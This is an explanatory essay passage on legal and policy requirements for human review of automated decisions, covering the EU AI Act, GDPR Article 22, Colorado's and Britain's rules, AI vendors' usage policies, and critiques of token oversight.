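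In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the proposal would let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could make it. Whether a reviewer was only a token would then matter less, because more organisations could lawfully decide without a human reviewer.

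### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, policing and deciding who receives public benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

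- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all, and
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. In a benefit office, the supplier would have to provide a way to reject a score and explain when scores are unreliable. The office would have to make sure that the caseworker knows how to reject a score and that her manager allows it.

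Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but it only requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little, as with the chess students who kept asking for AI tips. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could warn about over-reliance in the manual and a training video, and a deployer could show both to every caseworker, without either company learning whether the caseworkers notice errors.

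The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. If a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a photograph of a wanted man, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Because either person can reject the match, the rule should filter out more false matches but also more true ones, and it will help less if both misread the same blurred image. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes may lead to an arrest.

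None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's presumption

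Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act can apply even when a person reviews the decision, a position European courts reached only case by case. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and public benefits. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the act has no general exception for human review.

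On 19 November 2026, the Attorney General adopted rules that define this influence. Under the main provision, Rule 6.2, a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if it is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). An employer whose recruiter saw the score therefore has to show that it didn't materially influence the decision.

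In one example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. She can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't. Relevant evidence includes "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology). The employer can also show that the manager had enough time, expertise and authority for such a review, or that she made a decision inconsistent with the output.

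This requirement addresses the causes of deference more directly than a requirement that somebody sign off. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would have no review to document. Judge-first review would produce particularly good evidence, because the manager would record her first judgement before seeing the score. Hiding the score from her completely would not necessarily take the decision outside the law, since the rules also cover outputs that filter or narrow the information she considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

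The last type of evidence, disagreement with the system, is less sensible. It shows that the manager was free to disagree, but an employer who wants to collect it might encourage overrides for their own sake, and many of them will be wrong if the system is usually right. By this measure, a manager who reads every file and agrees each time because the scores are good will also look worse than one who overrides at random.

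If the act applies, the employer must send a rejected candidate an explanation of the system's role within 30 days. The candidate can then request human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and complete within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The reviewer must be trained, be able to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to system output", according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. However, a company has to offer the review only where this is commercially reasonable. If it declines, it must support its reasons with specific evidence, such as the cost or a lack of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

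California's rules take effect on the same day and treat human involvement more like Article 22 does. They apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), such involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter meets these requirements, the decision falls outside California's rules even if the recruiter gives the score considerable weight. The same decision could still be covered in Colorado, because the score influenced it.

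It's uncertain when Colorado will start enforcing its law. After adoption, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and 20 days from publication to become final. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued to stop the law and had 28 days after the rules' adoption to request an injunction (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). Under a court order, the Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the act, so a rejected candidate can't use it to sue.

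### Britain and Arizona

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The act thus puts the rule against token reviewers into statute, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. It also lets organisations automate many more significant decisions, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health information.

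Under the British test, a DWP employee who investigates a request for an advance without seeing the risk score is clearly involved in any decision to refuse it. It is less clear whether she is involved in the delay, because it begins when the model flags the request, before she opens the file. If a court considered the delay significant enough, DWP could not rely on her later review to show that a person had decided to impose it.

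Arizona has a narrower law, HB 2175, for health insurers. Since July 2026, a medical director has had to individually review every claim or prior authorisation that an insurer refuses as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. That would rule out signing off denials in batches without opening the patients' files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. But the law sets no minimum review time, and it applies only to denials, so insurers can approve requests without this review. Prioritising denials is defensible because a wrongful refusal can badly harm a patient, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

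### What AI developers require of their customers

Organisations increasingly build decision systems on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All three companies require customers to accept a usage policy that makes the customer responsible for human involvement.

| Policy | Required involvement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Usage Policies* (October 2025) | Human review | Automation of high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services |
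| Anthropic, *Usage Policy* (September 2025) | Review by a qualified professional before the content or decision is final | Consumer-facing uses in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing |
| Google, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) | Human supervision | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and social welfare |

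Anthropic is the most specific about the reviewer, and it requires customers to disclose that they use AI. But its requirement covers only consumer-facing uses, so it may not cover a recruiter who uses the model internally. OpenAI requires review but doesn't describe the reviewer's qualifications. Google's "supervision" is the loosest term, since a manager who watches a dashboard and could switch the system off is arguably supervising it, even if nobody examines individual cases.

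A customer could meet any of these requirements with a reviewer who accepts every output. The companies may be able to see that a customer sends thousands of CVs to a model and asks for a ranking, but they can't see whether a recruiter later reads the CVs. None of the policies requires the customer to measure or report what share of errors its reviewers catch. The policies are probably more useful for settling who is responsible after something goes wrong than for preventing it.

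### How anyone could check

People affected by a decision can rarely tell whether a review was genuine, and many don't know they can ask for one. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

An inspector could begin with records that most software already keeps. Suppose a recruiter received 240 ranked applicants and submitted her shortlist after two hours, an average of 30 seconds per applicant (again invented figures). If the log also shows that she opened only the first 20 files, she can't have considered the other 220 independently. An inspector can use such records to show that a review never took place, but not to show that a slower review was any good, because a recruiter can leave a file open without reading it.

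Some proposed tests are less reliable. Hennis suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome from the system often enough to prove that they can. Like Colorado's evidence of disagreement, this test could reward unjustified overrides.

Planting files with known errors among real cases would test more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. Offices would have an incentive to warn their staff, so a regulator should supply the test files and control when they arrive. Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Colorado's rules explicitly require such a test, so an organisation can comply by documenting the conditions for a good review without anyone finding out whether they led to better decisions.

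### Green's case against mandates

Ben Green has criticised the lack of a standard for "meaningful" oversight, but he thinks there is a more fundamental problem than vague wording. In 2021 he examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm in two ways.

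One harm of requiring human review is that it makes flawed systems acceptable. When critics consider an agency's proposed risk score inaccurate or unfair, lawmakers may respond by requiring a person to make the final decision. This appears to remove the danger, so the agency can use the score without having to show that it is good enough. The 2016 Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* fits this pattern. The defendant objected to the use of a secret commercial formula in his sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed it with warnings and restrictions, partly because the judge could disagree with the score, but left judges to work out whether they could recognise a wrong one.

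The other harm is to accountability. When a reviewed decision is wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer who failed to correct it, and the people who bought and designed the system escape scrutiny.

Green therefore wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. For example, a benefits office would test the model on past cases with real caseworkers, compare their decisions with those of caseworkers working without the model, and publish the error rates for different groups. If review added more errors than it removed, the office could not cite it as a safeguard.

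The experiments and field studies support his premise a good deal, but not enough to make it a general rule, because screeners in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores and people who are better than the model at a task tend to improve on its results. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because we can't observe how many flawed systems lawmakers would have rejected if they couldn't add a reviewer. Some agencies might instead have automated the decision completely.

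Evidence gathered before deployment has limits. Caseworkers in a trial know that someone is watching, and their attention may fade after a year of ordinary use. The model and the claimants will also change, so an agency would have to repeat the test. Amsterdam, for example, needed a live pilot to discover problems that its earlier tests had missed. These limits are reasons to keep testing after launch, but they don't justify letting an agency rely on a safeguard it has never tested.

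Canada's directive, which requires a human decision above a certain risk score, is an example of what he objects to. The score determines whether a reviewer is needed, but not how many errors the reviewer must catch.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a complex system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

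Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over a plane whose instruments gave them confusing information. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion centred on these. Elish argued that the automation had helped create the situation, partly by leaving pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had already warned about this loss of skill, and Elish added the question of blame.

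The same thing can happen in an office, even when there is no crash. Suppose a caseworker with two minutes per file refuses an honest claimant whom the system flagged. The claimant complains, and the manager finds that the caseworker overlooked a payslip on page 280. On record, she was trained and had formal authority to override the system, so the mistake looks like hers, and nobody has to discuss the two-minute limit or why the system flagged the claimant.

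Laws could make this outcome more or less likely. Under the GDPR and the AI Act, the main duties and fines fall on organisations, so a regulator would normally pursue the benefit office and not the caseworker. That doesn't protect her from her employer. Colorado's list of evidence helps here, because an employer who wants to prove that a review was independent has to document how much time the reviewer had, and a signature proves only who signed. If the reviewer had two minutes, that record is evidence against the employer.

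### Dignity and the right to contest

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still want a person involved. They argue that someone facing a serious decision is entitled to an answer from a person who can understand her reasons and take responsibility for the result. In their view, a system that treats her only as a set of data fails to respect her, even if its decisions are accurate. A French law of 1978 already reflected this idea by prohibiting courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality.

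The Uber drivers' problem went beyond accuracy, because Uber accused them of fraud and ended their work without letting them explain themselves. Even if the software had been right about 95 per cent of such drivers, the other 5 per cent would have had a strong complaint. On this view, the guilty drivers would have had one too, since even a guilty person is entitled to a hearing.

The appeal to dignity doesn't justify token review. If dignity requires that someone consider a driver's reasons, an employee who approves the software's decision in seconds doesn't respect the driver's dignity, and the company also misleads the driver by calling this a review. Dignity also doesn't obviously outweigh accuracy. A claimant who needs money for rent might prefer a correct automated payment to a respectful but mistaken refusal.

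The argument is most persuasive for review requested by the person affected. A claimant who contests a refusal can bring a payslip that the model never processed, and the reviewer has a specific objection to examine instead of a long queue of outputs that are mostly right. Green's criticism applies less to this kind of review, because the reviewer doesn't have to spot rare errors unaided. However, appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. An organisation that relied on appeals alone would leave the errors affecting everyone else uncorrected.
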